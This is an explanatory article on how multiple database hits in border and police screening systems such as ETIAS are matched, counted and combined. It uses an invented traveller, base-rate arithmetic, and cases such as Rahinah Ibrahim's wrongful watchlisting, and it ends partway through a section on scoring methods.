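# How multiple database hits add up in automated risk scoring and bias human reviewers

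## What a database hit is and what it leaves unproved

Border agencies, police forces and banks often check a person against several databases in a single search. A computer compares the person's details with alerts for wanted people, criminal records, police intelligence, lists of stolen passports, immigration records or sanctions lists, and reports each match as a hit. A reviewer, who may be an official or an analyst, then examines the case and decides or recommends what happens to the person. One hit is a reason to look further but seldom proves much. Several hits can look like a body of evidence, and sometimes they are, but they can also all come from a single record or clerical mistake.

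João Silva, an invented traveller, is a 41-year-old electrician from Recife, Brazil, who wants to spend two weeks with his sister in Lisbon. He needs no visa, but under rules the European Union has adopted but not yet put into effect, he will have to apply online for a travel authorisation. His application produces three hits. His passport number appears in the database of lost and stolen passports kept by Interpol, the international police organisation. The EU's register of border crossings shows that an officer at Lisbon airport refused him entry a year ago. His name and year of birth also match those of a man in the files of Europol, the EU's police agency, whom investigators link to a smuggling ring.

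João has done nothing wrong. A clerk in Brazil mistyped the number of someone else's stolen passport and reported João's as stolen instead. The officer in Lisbon turned him back because of that report. The man in the Europol file is a different João Silva, which is a common name. The reviewer knows none of this and sees only a stolen passport, a refusal at the border and a link to organised crime.

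His application would go through the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which will screen travellers who need no visa for a short stay. The system has no start date. The EU postponed it again in August 2026 (Euronews, *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again*, 2026), and in October Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) described a launch before the end of the year as unlikely. But the system's rules are public and unusually detailed, so they show clearly what a hit is supposed to be.

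The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018), which created ETIAS, defines a hit as a match between the personal data in an application and either a record or a screening rule. A record is information already stored about a person, a passport or a phone number. A screening rule is a profile of traits that flags anyone who fits it, whether or not a record about that person exists. The regulation allows a rule to combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and occupation, but a rule may not rest on sex or age alone. If the authorities wrote a rule for men in their forties from Recife with João's level of education, he would produce a fourth hit even if the authorities had no record of him.

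Some of the records are watchlist entries. A watchlist names people whom an authority suspects or wants checked, and the authority usually doesn't need proof to add someone. The ETIAS watchlist covers people whom police suspect of terrorism or other serious crime, or whom they have "factual indications or reasonable grounds" to believe will commit such a crime. An entry can be just a phone number, a home address or an IP address. Before adding an entry, Europol or the member state responsible must determine that the information is accurate and important enough to include, and it must then review the entry at least once a year.

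Many systems also compute a risk score, a number or category that ranks people for attention. The British government used to sort visa applications into green, amber and red, but dropped the tool after a legal challenge alleging discrimination (Karaiskou and Vavoula, *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*). Computers and officials divide the work in much the same way whether the system produces a score or a list of hits. Typically, a computer flags a traveller as suspicious, and an immigration officer decides whether to let the traveller pass, based partly on that flag (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024, *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders*).

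### What the databases hold

The kinds of record behind a hit differ considerably in what someone had to know or do before the record existed.

| Kind of database | Examples | What an entry means |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted-person and entry-ban alerts | Schengen Information System (SIS) | A state wants the person arrested, discreetly checked, found or kept out |
| Criminal records | ECRIS-TCN, an index of convictions of non-EU nationals | A court in a member state convicted the person |
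| Police intelligence | Europol data, ETIAS watchlist | Police hold information about the person, often short of proof |
| Travel documents | Interpol's two passport databases, SIS | Someone reported the document lost, stolen or invalid, or an Interpol notice mentions it |
| Immigration history | Entry/Exit System, Visa Information System, Eurodac | The person crossed a border, overstayed, met with a refusal, applied for a visa or sought asylum |
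| Sanctions lists | United Nations, EU and national lists | A public authority restricts dealings with the person or firm |

ETIAS will search every kind in the table except sanctions lists, which matter mostly to banks and other financial firms. *Regulation (EU) 2021/1152* (2021), which connected ETIAS to the other systems, allows a search of the two Interpol databases only if it reveals nothing to the country that owns the alert.

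A conviction and an intelligence report are very different grounds for suspicion, because a court has tested the conviction and perhaps nobody has tested the report. Some entries are no grounds for suspicion. An applicant's presence in Eurodac counts as a hit, even though the database mainly holds the fingerprints of people who asked for asylum, which is lawful, or crossed a border irregularly. A child's application also produces a hit when a parent or guardian has an entry ban.

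### Three questions behind every hit

A hit alone is not enough for a sound decision, because it does not prove that the record is about the same person, that it is correct, or that it is relevant. In João's case, a relevant record is one that bears on whether his presence would pose a security, immigration or epidemic risk.

The computer matches identities loosely by design. Under the 2021 regulation, a hit arises where all or some of the data correspond "fully or partially" to a record. ETIAS takes no fingerprints or photographs, so the comparison relies on details such as names, dates and document numbers. A strict rule would miss a wanted man who spells his name another way, but the loose rule also produces false hits, which link a person to a record about someone else. Staff of the ETIAS Central Unit, at the EU's border agency, therefore have 12 hours to compare the application with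 the record. If the data do not correspond, they delete the hit. If the data correspond, or if doubt remains, they pass the case to a national unit, where the reviewer works. Watchlist hits go to the national unit whatever the result of that check. Nothing in the Europol file rules João out, so doubt remains and his hit goes to the national unit.

That check cannot catch a record error, which is a fault in the record itself. João's passport number matches the Interpol entry digit for digit, which makes the clerk's mistake more convincing. Karaiskou and Vavoula cite a survey by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency that found a large amount of inaccurate data in SIS and the Visa Information System, including misspelt names, the wrong sex or nationality, and birth dates that officials entered without knowing them. They add that Europol has used information it had itself graded as unconfirmed,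 and that some governments have misused Interpol notices to pursue political opponents abroad. A correct match can also be unlawful if the system should already have deleted the record. Karaiskou and Vavoula do not give a rate for any of these problems.

João's refusal at Lisbon airport passes both tests because he is the man in the record and the officer did refuse him entry. But the refusal is only as relevant to the decision as the reason for it, which was the passport report. Refusals at the border are also weak signs of danger. According to European Commission figures that VisasNews reported, officers using the new border register refused entry to 32,000 people and considered nearly 800 of them, about 2.5%, a threat to internal security. Almost 7,000 of the others had overstayed on an earlier visit, which may well matter for immigration risk but is very weak evidence of a security risk.

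When a screening rule flags João for being a 41-year-old electrician from Recife, the question is whether a reviewer can learn anything more about him from those traits, not whether they are accurate. The rule's only evidence is what other people with similar traits did in the past.

In practice, a "yes" on identity easily becomes a "yes" on all three questions, partly because of the vocabulary. Under the ETIAS rules, a "false hit" is one where the data do not correspond, so a correct match to a wrong record is officially a confirmed hit. For two kinds of hit, a match is legally enough for refusal. The national unit must refuse applicants if SIS contains an entry ban on them or a report that their passport is lost, stolen or invalid. This is defensible for entry bans, since another authority has already decided the matter, but it means the reviewer must refuse even if that authority was wrong.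 If the clerk's typing error had ended up in SIS as well as Interpol's database, João's reviewer would have had to refuse him.

For nearly all other hits, the law requires the national unit to assess the risk and record its reasons. The unit may never refuse someone automatically because of a screening rule. The 2021 regulation also requires reviewers to give particular consideration to the absence of an entry ban when an applicant has a flagged conviction but no ban. Karaiskou and Vavoula doubt that this is enough, because the rules do not oblige reviewers to consider the facts of the individual case. They also expect the hit itself to influence the reviewer's judgement, a tendency known as automation bias. ETIAS has not processed any applications, so for this system that remains a prediction. In Eurodac, however, wrong records have already led to decisions against people that courts later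 overturned.

### What one hit is worth

How much a hit should change a reviewer's estimate of risk depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The base rate is the share of all people screened who pose the risk in question. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the hit is for a person who poses the risk than for one who does not.

Suppose that one applicant in 10,000 poses a real risk, and that a database produces a hit for half of those who do and for 1% of those who do not. These are made-up figures, but they describe a rather good database. The likelihood ratio is 0.50 divided by 0.01, or 50. Now let a million people apply:

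- 100 of them pose the risk, and 50 of these get a hit.
- 999,900 do not, and 9,999 of these get a hit.

That makes 10,049 hits, of which 50 concern someone who poses the risk. The probability that a person with one hit poses the risk is therefore 50 divided by 10,049, or about 0.5%. The calculation is quicker with odds. Before the hit, the odds are 1 to 9,999, and the hit multiplies them by 50, which gives about 1 to 200.

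Reviewers who open only the 10,049 files with a hit, about 1% of the total, will see half of all the applicants who pose a risk, which is a strong case for screening. But the odds are still about 200 to 1 that any one of the applicants with a hit is harmless. A reviewer who feels that a hit makes an applicant "probably" dangerous overestimates the probability by a factor of about a hundred. A single hit would need a likelihood ratio of 9,999 to raise that probability to a half.

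Even after an identity check, most hits can still be on harmless people. The 1% of harmless people who get a hit do so because of a false hit, a record error or an accurate record that has no bearing on the risk. If the Central Unit's check removed half of these hits and none of the hits on people who do pose a risk, the likelihood ratio would double to 100. The probability that a person with a confirmed hit poses a risk would then be about 1%, up from 0.5% before the check.

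The meaning of a hit depends on the base rate more than people tend to expect. If detectives use the same database on a group in which one person in 100 poses the risk, someone with a single hit has a probability of about 34% of posing it. An investigator who learned to trust hits in that setting and then moves to screening tourists will overestimate the probability by a factor of almost 70.

Real values for these rates are hard to find. Once ETIAS is running, the Central Unit will have to report regularly to the Commission on false hits, which should help show how often a hit points to the wrong person. It won't have to report hits like the one on João's passport, which correctly matched a record that was itself wrong.

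João has three hits, but two of them came from the same typing error by a clerk, so they are not independent. If all three were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 50, a reviewer could multiply the ratios, and the case against him would look overwhelming. His file leaves open how much several hits prove together and how seeing them affects the judgement of the person who has to decide.

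## How a match arises, and how one record can produce several

João is linked to a smuggling ring only because a computer matched him to another man with similar details. His other two hits were correctly matched to him, but both repeat a single typing error made by a clerk.

### Names and dates

The same man can appear in one database as João Silva and in another as SILVA, JOAO DA, and a clerk who swaps day and month records a 3 July birthday as 7 March. A matching program therefore starts by normalising the data, which means stripping accents, putting all names in capitals, separating first names from surnames and writing every date in one format. Then it compares the two records field by field. It may require passport numbers to match exactly but accept names that differ by a letter or two or sound alike.

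The program next has to work out how much each agreement is worth. Many systems use a method that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), which needs two probabilities for each field:

- *m* is the probability that the field agrees when both records describe the same person. It is below 1 because clerks mistype and people change their names.
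- *u* is the probability that the field agrees by coincidence when the records describe different people.

If the field agrees, the program adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the pair's total. If it disagrees, the program adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is negative. A blank field adds nothing. The ratio *m*/*u* is a likelihood ratio for whether two records describe the same person, and has no bearing on whether that person is dangerous.

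With made-up probabilities, the comparison between João and the man in the Europol file could look like this:

| Field that agrees | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname (Silva) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 4.2 |
| First name (João) | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | 5.6 |
| Year of birth | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | 5.6 |

The weights add up to 15.4. Adding logarithms multiplies the ratios, so the three agreements are about 43,000 times more probable if the records describe one man than if they describe two.

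Coincidence alone produces all three agreements in one of every 50,000 pairs of different men (0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02). If the program compares João with 100,000 records of other men, it should find about two that match. If one applicant in 100 really has a record in that database, only about 0.4% of the matches on these three fields would be correct, even with a ratio of 43,000.

If the surname were rare, shared by only one man in 10,000, agreement on it would have a weight of 13.2 instead of 4.2, and the expected number of coincidental matches would fall from two to 0.004. Some programs take the name's frequency into account. If a program instead gives every surname the same average weight, its scores understate how many false hits people with common names get.

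When a police record has few details about a suspect, an innocent namesake is harder to rule out, for a similar reason. If the Europol file had given a different year of birth, that field would have contributed −4.3 and João's total would have dropped to 5.5. If it had given no year, only his name could have lowered his total, and the name agrees.

Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds for the total. The program treats pairs above the upper threshold as matches and discards pairs below the lower one. A clerk examines everything in between. They proved that, for any error rates the operator accepts, ranking pairs by this total leaves the clerk as few cases as possible. The operator sets the thresholds according to which errors it considers worse. A security agency that fears missing a wanted man more than delaying a tourist will set them low, and its reviewers will see more false hits.

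The proof doesn't guarantee that the weights are right. Adding them assumes that, among pairs of different people, agreement on one field makes agreement on another no more likely. Names break this assumption. Suppose one man in ten in a database speaks Portuguese, 5% of those men are called Silva and, independently, 2% are called João, and nobody else has either name. Then 0.5% of all the men are Silvas and 0.2% are Joãos. Multiplying these rates predicts one João Silva in 100,000, but the real figure is one in 10,000. So even within a single hit, a program can count one fact (that both men speak Portuguese) as two pieces of evidence.

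The American credit bureau TransUnion sold businesses an alert that compared only a customer's first and last name, not their birth date, with a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. In 2011 a car dealer in California ran a credit check on Sergio Ramirez, saw the alert and refused to sell him a car because he was on a "terrorist list". Ramirez was not on the list, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried such an alert. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court allowed only 1,853 of them to claim damages for it, because TransUnion had sent their reports to a business during the period in question. The other 6,332 had the same misleading alert in their files, but the Court considered that an alert nobody had read had not yet harmed them.

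### Faces and fingerprints

Biometric matching avoids the problem of common names. Software turns an image of a face or fingerprint into a list of measurements, called a template, and scores how similar two templates are. Two images of the same finger never give identical templates, because pressure, angle and dirt vary, so the operator again has to choose a threshold. The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold.

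At an airport gate, the software compares a traveller's face with one passport photograph, so a false-match rate of one in a million is excellent. When the software searches a database, it compares the face with every stored template, and each comparison could produce a false match. If the database holds *N* templates, the expected number of false hits per search is about *N* times the false-match rate. The chance of at least one false hit is 1 − (1 − false-match rate)^*N*.

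*Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (Adensamer and Klausner, 2021), a review of automation in policing, gives the sizes of three EU databases. The table combines these sizes with an invented false-match rate of one in 100 million.

| Database | Size | Expected false hits per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurodac (2019) | 5 million sets of fingerprints | 0.05 | 5% |
| Visa Information System (2018) | 27 million applications | 0.27 | 24% |
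| Entry/Exit System (projection for 2025) | 295 million people | 2.95 | 95% |

Real systems can do better or worse than this, but at any fixed threshold, a database ten times as large produces about ten times as many false hits. Operators can raise the threshold to reduce false hits, but the system then misses more of the people it is meant to find.

The EU is also linking its databases. Karaiskou and Vavoula describe a shared matching service that will hold the biometric templates from all the underlying systems. Searching them together makes it easier to catch someone who uses two identities, which is one reason for building the service, but it also raises *N*. Adensamer and Klausner note that as databases grow and merge, a search becomes more likely to find a close match even when the person who left the fingerprint is in none of them. The examiner then sees an innocent person whose prints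 are unusually similar to the culprit's, because the software searched millions of records for the closest match.

The formula treats all strangers as equally similar, but people look more like others of their own sex, age and ancestry. A search is therefore more likely to return a false match for someone from a group with many entries in the database. Adensamer and Klausner argue that racial profiling has put people of colour into police fingerprint and DNA databases far more often than others. They add that some groups appear too rarely in the images used to train facial recognition, which makes the software less reliable for those groups.

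### How many hits survive a check

Under EU law, airlines send passengers' booking data to a police unit in each member state, whose computers compare it with police databases and patterns of suspicious travel. Staff must check every hit before anyone acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) noted that these checks had found the hit to be wrong for at least five out of six people the computers flagged in 2018 and 2019.

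The Court's figure of "at least five out of six" comes from a working document by the European Commission (2020). In 2018, the computers flagged 0.25% of all passengers, and staff passed 0.04% of all passengers on to the police or another authority. In 2019, the figures were 0.59% and 0.11%. Staff therefore dropped 84% of flagged passengers in 2018 and 81% in 2019, so the Court's figure is right for the first year and slightly too high for the second.

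The Commission considers the same figures a success because the system leaves more than 99% of passengers alone and the checks remove most of the errors. It also cites people the police would probably have missed otherwise, including a smuggler carrying 4 kg of heroin whose booking fitted a pattern drawn from earlier arrests. Both interpretations are fair, as expected when the base rate is low.

More recent data from Germany show a higher share of confirmed matches. According to the Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), in which the German government answered questions from members of parliament, the system processed data on about 177 million passengers in 2025, counting frequent flyers more than once. It produced 242,427 cases from database matches and 4,615 from travel patterns. Staff confirmed and passed on 100,406 of these, or about 41%. The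 other 59% is still a majority, but it is much smaller than the unconfirmed share in the EU figures for 2018 and 2019. The matching may have improved, or German staff may confirm matches more readily.

A confirmed hit can also rest on a faulty record. An identity check can catch the Commission's example of a false hit, a passenger who shares a name with somebody on a watchlist, but it cannot catch a record error like the one on João's passport. In Germany, 76,204 of the cases passed on in 2025 came from alerts on objects, which include lost and stolen documents, and the government has no figures on their outcomes.

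In 12,819 cases, about 5% of all those the computers produced, officers met the passenger and established that this was the person in an alert. The other 95% cannot all be counted as errors, because some of those passengers never took their flights and the 12,819 excludes alerts on objects.

### What is wrong with the records

Of those 12,819 encounters, only 1,556 involved an alert for arrest, while 7,957 (62%) involved an alert for observing, questioning or searching the person. Alerts of the second kind can be issued on much weaker grounds than an arrest warrant. Under one type, the discreet check, police who come across the person note the time, place and companions and report back without letting the person know.

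According to Karaiskou and Vavoula, member states differ widely in how they use discreet-check alerts in SIS, and some entered them in bulk after terrorist attacks. A traveller who matches a bulk alert will look as suspicious as one whom investigators singled out after months of work, because the hit shows the type of alert but usually not the standard that the issuing state applied.

The same loss of information affects Europol's unconfirmed data, politically motivated Interpol notices and misspelt entries in SIS and the Visa Information System. The Fundamental Rights Agency traced the misspellings partly to a lack of training. In each case somebody knew, or could have found out, that the record was weak, but the officer who sees the hit at a foreign border doesn't have that information.

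Errors in a record can also work in a suspect's favour. A wrong birth date lowers the score for the person the police are looking for and raises it for a namesake born on that date. Agencies respond by loosening the match criteria, which recovers the suspect but also produces false hits on more namesakes, including people who have no record at all.

### From one record to several hits

Each fault described so far has produced one hit. A fault can also produce more than one hit in several ways, some of which involve no mistake.

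A database can record the same event twice. Karaiskou and Vavoula give the example of Eurodac, the asylum fingerprint database. Staff cannot change a file's registration number, so if they make a mistake while registering someone, they have to start again. The person then has two records with different numbers and dates, and a later search returns two hits. A reviewer can mistake these for two separate asylum applications, perhaps by someone who tried again after a first attempt failed.

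Different databases can also record the same event for different purposes. Suppose a court in Lyon convicts a Brazilian visitor of dealing drugs, and the French authorities then ban her from the Schengen area. The conviction goes into ECRIS-TCN, the criminal-records index, and the ban goes into SIS so that border guards know to turn her away. If she flies to Madrid anyway, an officer refuses her entry and the Entry/Exit System stores the refusal. If she applies for an ETIAS travel authorisation and the national unit refuses it, ETIAS keeps that refusal too, and her next application will match it.

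Each of these records is accurate and useful. A border guard needs to know about the ban, and a judge about the conviction. Keeping the information in more than one place also protects against error, since a misspelt name may defeat a search of one database but not another. But the four hits a reviewer sees all concern the one offence she committed. How much they prove together depends on whether the reviewer can tell that they are related.

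João's refusal at Lisbon airport happened the same way, except that his began with a typing error. An officer acted on a record, and the system stored the officer's action as a second record. The second record is harder to correct than the first. If Interpol deletes the passport number tomorrow, the Entry/Exit System will still show, accurately, that an officer refused him entry.

Sometimes the computer receives the same data repeatedly. Airlines sent Germany about 628 million sets of booking data for those 177 million passengers in 2025, about three and a half each, and one passenger on one flight can set off several hits. According to the Bundestag document, the German system assigns these hits to a single case. This works because they share a passenger and a flight. It's much harder to recognise that a conviction in one country's index and a refusal at another country's airport have the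 same cause, since the two entries may share only the person's name.

Police in Germany and neighbouring countries spent years looking for a woman they called the Phantom of Heilbronn. According to Adensamer and Klausner, her DNA connected her to at least 40 crime scenes, with offences ranging from burglary to murder. The DNA belonged to a worker at a factory that made the cotton swabs investigators used to collect samples. The laboratories had matched it correctly each time. Each new match seemed to confirm that a dangerous serial offender was at large, but all the matches came from the swabs.

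### The case of Rahinah Ibrahim

In November 2004 Kevin Kelley, an agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), filled in a form to put Rahinah Ibrahim on several watchlists. Ibrahim was a Malaysian architect and university lecturer studying for a doctorate at Stanford University. Her lawsuit took almost a decade and produced an unusually full account of what happened to that form. The trial judge, Alsup (2014), set out the facts in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* after hearing the witnesses. *Ibrahim v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2019), the Ninth Circuit's decision in an appeal about her lawyers' fees, retold them with some additions.

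The form listed six watchlists, each with a box, under the words "It is recommended that the subject NOT be entered". Kelley ticked the boxes for the four lists he wanted her on: the State Department's list for visa officers (called CLASS), a list of air passengers selected for extra searches, and two lists that the United States shares with Canada and Australia. He left the other two boxes empty, and so put her on a border-inspection list and on the no-fly list, which bars people from boarding aircraft. Salon's *No-fly list nightmare's suspicious explanation* (2014) quotes Alsup calling this a "plain, old-fashioned, monumental error". Kelley learned of the error in September 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath.

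Ibrahim's name went from the form into the Terrorist Screening Database, which the government had created after the attacks of 11 September 2001 so that agencies could combine what they knew. That database supplies names to other agencies' watchlists. On 2 January 2005, Ibrahim arrived at San Francisco airport to fly to a conference in Hawaii. The airline found her on the no-fly list and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours.

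Officials realised almost at once that she should not be on the no-fly list and took her off it. She flew to Hawaii the next day and then home to Malaysia. But she stayed in the central database and, according to Alsup, on CLASS and the list for extra searches. The form as Kelley filled it in should have kept her off both, and neither court explains how she got onto them.

The day after Ibrahim's arrest, an official in the State Department's visa office wrote to a colleague about a group of visas to revoke, including hers. All the cases came from the same FBI watchlist file, and the official noted that they contained "virtually no derogatory information". The office did not have time to phone the agent in charge of each case to find out why the FBI was investigating the person, so it decided to treat the existence of an investigation as a sufficient first sign that the person might be barred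 for terrorism.

The State Department revoked her student visa on 31 January. A week later another official told the embassy in Kuala Lumpur that there was "law enforcement interest in her as a potential terrorist", and that the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later". The same official guessed that she would probably qualify for a new visa. The department's next record, a note in CLASS, included none of that doubt. It was meant to warn any visa officer who dealt with her in future that terrorism law might bar her from the country. When she tried to fly back in March to see a seriously ill adviser, the airline would not let her board.

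Kelley's wrongly ticked boxes caused the arrest, but they do not explain the loss of her visa. The visa office acted because the FBI had opened an investigation, and it would presumably have done the same if he had completed the form correctly. It is still unknown why the FBI first took an interest in her. Kelley interviewed her in December 2004, after he had filled in the form, and asked about her research, her husband, her involvement in the Muslim community and a terrorist organisation that she knew only from the news. Alsup considered it plausible that the FBI chose to interview her because of her origins and religion, but he did not decide the point. Until 2007, each agency used its own rules for adding people to the central database.

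Removing her from the watchlists proved much harder than adding her. In December 2005 officials removed her from the list for extra searches, but around the same time they added her to the Canadian and Australian lists. In February 2006 a government agent asked for her to be removed from every watchlist because the case was closed and she had "no nexus to terrorism". She was removed from the central database that September, but the court records do not show whether she was also removed from all the connected lists. She was put back in the database in March 2007 and removed again in May. The government never explained either change.

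In 2009 she applied for a visa to attend her own court case. The visa officer asked Washington for advice and was told that information had "surfaced" that would support a refusal on terrorism grounds. While the application was pending, the government put her back into the central database under a secret exception to its usual standard of reasonable suspicion, and from there her name went to CLASS and a border database. The officer refused the visa in December and wrote "(Terrorist)" on the form beside the section of the law.

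It is impossible to know how much of this second round goes back to 2004, because the government claimed that its reasons were state secrets and it may have had other information. But at the December 2013 trial, its lawyers conceded that Ibrahim was not a threat to national security and, according to the Ninth Circuit, that she never had been. She could not attend because the government had refused her another visa. Her daughter, an American citizen who was due to testify, missed her flight because of a separate watchlist error, which officials soon corrected.

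By then an official looking up Ibrahim could have found an FBI terrorism investigation, an arrest at an airport, a revoked visa, a warning in CLASS, entries on lists shared with two allied countries and a refusal marked "Terrorist". At least the first four resulted from one agent's decision to nominate her, and the visa official who handled her file had found almost nothing to support it. Alsup ordered the government to find and remove every reference to Kelley's mistaken entries in all its watchlists and records. He did not order it to give her a visa, and she had still not been able to return to the United States five years later, when the appeals court ruled on her lawyers' fees.

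## How separate hits become one file or one score

The United States had linked the watchlists on which Ibrahim's name appeared because real attackers had got through when agencies did not share their records. By early 2000 the Central Intelligence Agency knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a US visa, but it did not ask other agencies to watchlist him until August 2001. By then he was in the country, and on 11 September he helped hijack one of the planes.

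The best-known European example is Anis Amri, a Tunisian who had spent about four years in Italian prisons before he entered Germany in 2015. He used at least 14 identities there. Many of the offices that registered asylum seekers that year could not compare fingerprints with each other's records, so they could not tell when someone had already registered under another name. On 19 December 2016 he hijacked a lorry and drove it into a Christmas market in Berlin. He killed 12 people, including the lorry's driver.

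A shared fingerprint search could have connected Amri's identities much sooner. His records were also more informative when combined. They covered separate events recorded by different people: a prison term in Italy, benefit fraud under false names, drug dealing and contact with Islamist preachers.

But by 2016 the German authorities had already connected much of this information. Police in North Rhine-Westphalia classified Amri as a potential attacker in February, and federal and state officials discussed him several times at their joint counter-terrorism centre. Berlin police stopped following him in June because they thought he was a small-time drug dealer. Bruno Jost, a former federal prosecutor who investigated the case for the Berlin government, concluded in 2017 that the police could probably have had him arrested for the drug dealing. The case is good evidence for linking one person's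 identities, but much weaker evidence that officials make better decisions when they have more hits.

### How ETIAS builds a file

ETIAS would not have screened Amri, who crossed the Mediterranean by boat and came from a country whose citizens need a visa. It is meant for people like João. When he applies, the central computer creates a file and links it to any earlier applications he has made. Under the European Union's 2018 regulation, as amended in 2021, it then does the following:

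1. It compares his details with earlier ETIAS applications, the EU's police, border, visa, asylum and criminal-record databases, and Interpol's two passport databases.
2. It checks his answers to questions about past convictions, stays in conflict zones and orders to leave a country.
3. It compares his details with the ETIAS watchlist.
4. It checks whether he fits any of the screening rules.

The computer records a reference to each hit in João's file. For hits on a database or the watchlist, it also records which member state, or Europol, supplied the data. If there are no hits and João has answered no to all the questions, it issues the authorisation and no official looks at his application. Every file that reaches a reviewer therefore contains at least one reason for suspicion.

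One rule does prevent double counting, but only for alerts in SIS. According to the regulation's chapter on *The ETIAS Screening Rules and the ETIAS Watchlist*, Europol and the member states must check whether a planned watchlist entry matches a SIS alert and, if it does, leave the entry off the watchlist. If Europol holds intelligence about a man in its own files and also puts him on the watchlist, his application can still produce two hits from the same intelligence.

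The screening rules can also repeat information. The European Commission bases the risks behind them partly on statistics about groups of travellers whom border guards often turn away or ETIAS often refuses. João's refusal at Lisbon airport would count towards those statistics. If enough Brazilians were refused, a new rule could flag other Brazilians, and any ETIAS refusals that followed would enter the next round of statistics. The Commission must review the risks at least every six months, so it could notice this pattern, but it could not tell from the figures alone which refusals were mistakes.

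When the Central Unit checks for false hits, its staff see the application, any earlier applications and all the hits at once. If the only hit in a file is false, they delete it and the computer issues the authorisation. The 2018 text contains no instruction to delete a false hit that appears alongside others. Under that text, the file goes to a national unit, whose staff have access to "any hits triggered during the automated processing". A reviewer there may therefore still see a false hit because another hit was correct.

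The country that reviews the case depends on who supplied the data. If several member states did, a state with an arrest alert comes first, followed by one with an entry ban and then one that reported the passport. Brazil reported João's passport, so if Europol compiled its smuggling file without data from a member state, Portugal is the only member state behind any of his hits. Portugal, which turned him away, would then review his case.

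The reviewer's freedom to decide varies a great deal with the type of hit, as the European Union's rules for national units show:

| What the file contains | What the national unit must do |
|---|---|
| An entry ban in SIS | Refuse |
| A report in SIS that the passport is lost, stolen or invalid | Refuse |
| A negative opinion from another member state whose data caused a hit | Refuse |
| A negative opinion from Europol | Decide, and record the reasons if it approves |
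| An arrest alert in SIS | Assess the risk and decide |
| A hit in Interpol's databases, Europol's data, Eurodac, or records of overstays and refusals | Assess the risk and decide |
| A watchlist hit | Assess the security risk and decide |
| A screening-rule hit | Assess the person individually and decide |

Someone a member state wants to arrest can therefore still receive an authorisation, while someone with an entry ban cannot. This makes some sense because a wanted person who travels will meet border guards who can make the arrest. Even when refusal is compulsory, a state can make an exception in special cases and admit the person to its own territory only.

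In the third row of the table, one hit may have more influence than its content deserves. Suppose Spain had supplied the smuggling record years before Portugal turned João away. Portugal would still review the case, but it would have to consult Spain, whose officials could read the whole application file. They might ignore a match on a common name on its own, but find it alarming next to a stolen passport and a refusal at the border. If they objected, Portugal would have to refuse João, even though two of the three hits behind the objection came from a typing error in Brazil.

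Spain would have 60 hours to reply, and no reply would count as approval. The procedure normally has to end within 96 hours of the application. If the reviewer asks for more documents, João has 10 days to send them and the reviewer gets another 96 hours. In exceptional cases the reviewer can invite him to an interview. Asking him about the passport would probably be the quickest way to find the mistake, but under the regulation the reviewer decides whether to ask, unless a consulted state requests more information.

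Nobody has yet used this procedure on a real applicant. Corry (2026), in *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*, attributed the August postponement to technical failures in the Entry/Exit System. The application portal was still closed in October (Corry, 2026, *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*). In November, the Macedonian news outlet Pari gave 2027 as the expected launch year but no date (Пари, *ПАТУВАЊА ВО ЕУ*).

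### The revised visa procedure

Travellers who need a visa go through a different procedure, which the EU revised in 2021. Under the new rules, the Visa Information System searches largely the same databases as ETIAS, along with the ETIAS watchlist and screening rules of its own. But a consular official examines every visa application, whether or not it produces a hit. The official also has evidence that an ETIAS reviewer normally lacks, such as bank statements, a hotel booking or an employer's letter, so a hit is one item in a larger file.

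In the revised visa system, visa staff also check only the less sensitive hits. A designated national authority verifies hits on arrest alerts, convictions, Europol's data or the watchlist and sends back a reasoned opinion. An entry ban in SIS still rules out an ordinary visa, but most other hits leave the decision to the consulate.

The visa official may then read one opinion instead of several sensitive hits. This helps if the designated authority has noticed that the hits share a source. If it has not, the overlap becomes harder to find, because the official sees the authority's conclusion but may not see all the records behind it.

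### Four ways to combine hits

In ETIAS and the visa system, people decide what several hits mean together. Other systems first calculate a combined score, which depends heavily on the method used. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a border agency gives João's passport hit 30 points, his refusal 20 and his match with the smuggler 40.

**Any hit triggers a review.** Under this method, which ETIAS uses, João's case goes to a reviewer whether he has one hit or ten. The method makes no assumption about whether his hits are related. Dependence between hits affects only how many people need a review. If each of ten databases flags 1% of harmless travellers and the hits are independent, about 9.6% of those travellers (1 − 0.99¹⁰) will have at least one hit. If all ten databases flag the same people, only 1% will. Adding a database that overlaps with the others therefore creates fewer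 extra cases, but the agency also learns less from it.

**The highest score counts.** João scores 40, from the match with the smuggler, and the typing error makes no difference. This method ignores the weaker hits. That is right when they repeat the strongest one, but wrong for somebody like Amri, whose minor offences and contacts came from separate events. The method also doesn't remove the problem of large databases, because each additional database gives a harmless person another chance of a high-scoring false hit.

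**The system adds the points.** João scores 90, and 50 of those points come from the typing error. If the agency examines everyone above 60, the error takes him from 40, below the threshold, to 90, above it. When points are added this way, a hit counts for the same number of points whatever else is in the file. A refusal adds 20 points even if the officer turned the traveller away because of the passport report that has already added 30.

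**A trained model weighs the hits.** A statistical program looks for the weights that would best have predicted the outcomes of past cases. One common type, logistic regression, adds weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Its designers can include an extra term for two hits that occur together:

score = 30 × passport + 20 × refusal + 40 × Europol − 15 × (passport × refusal)

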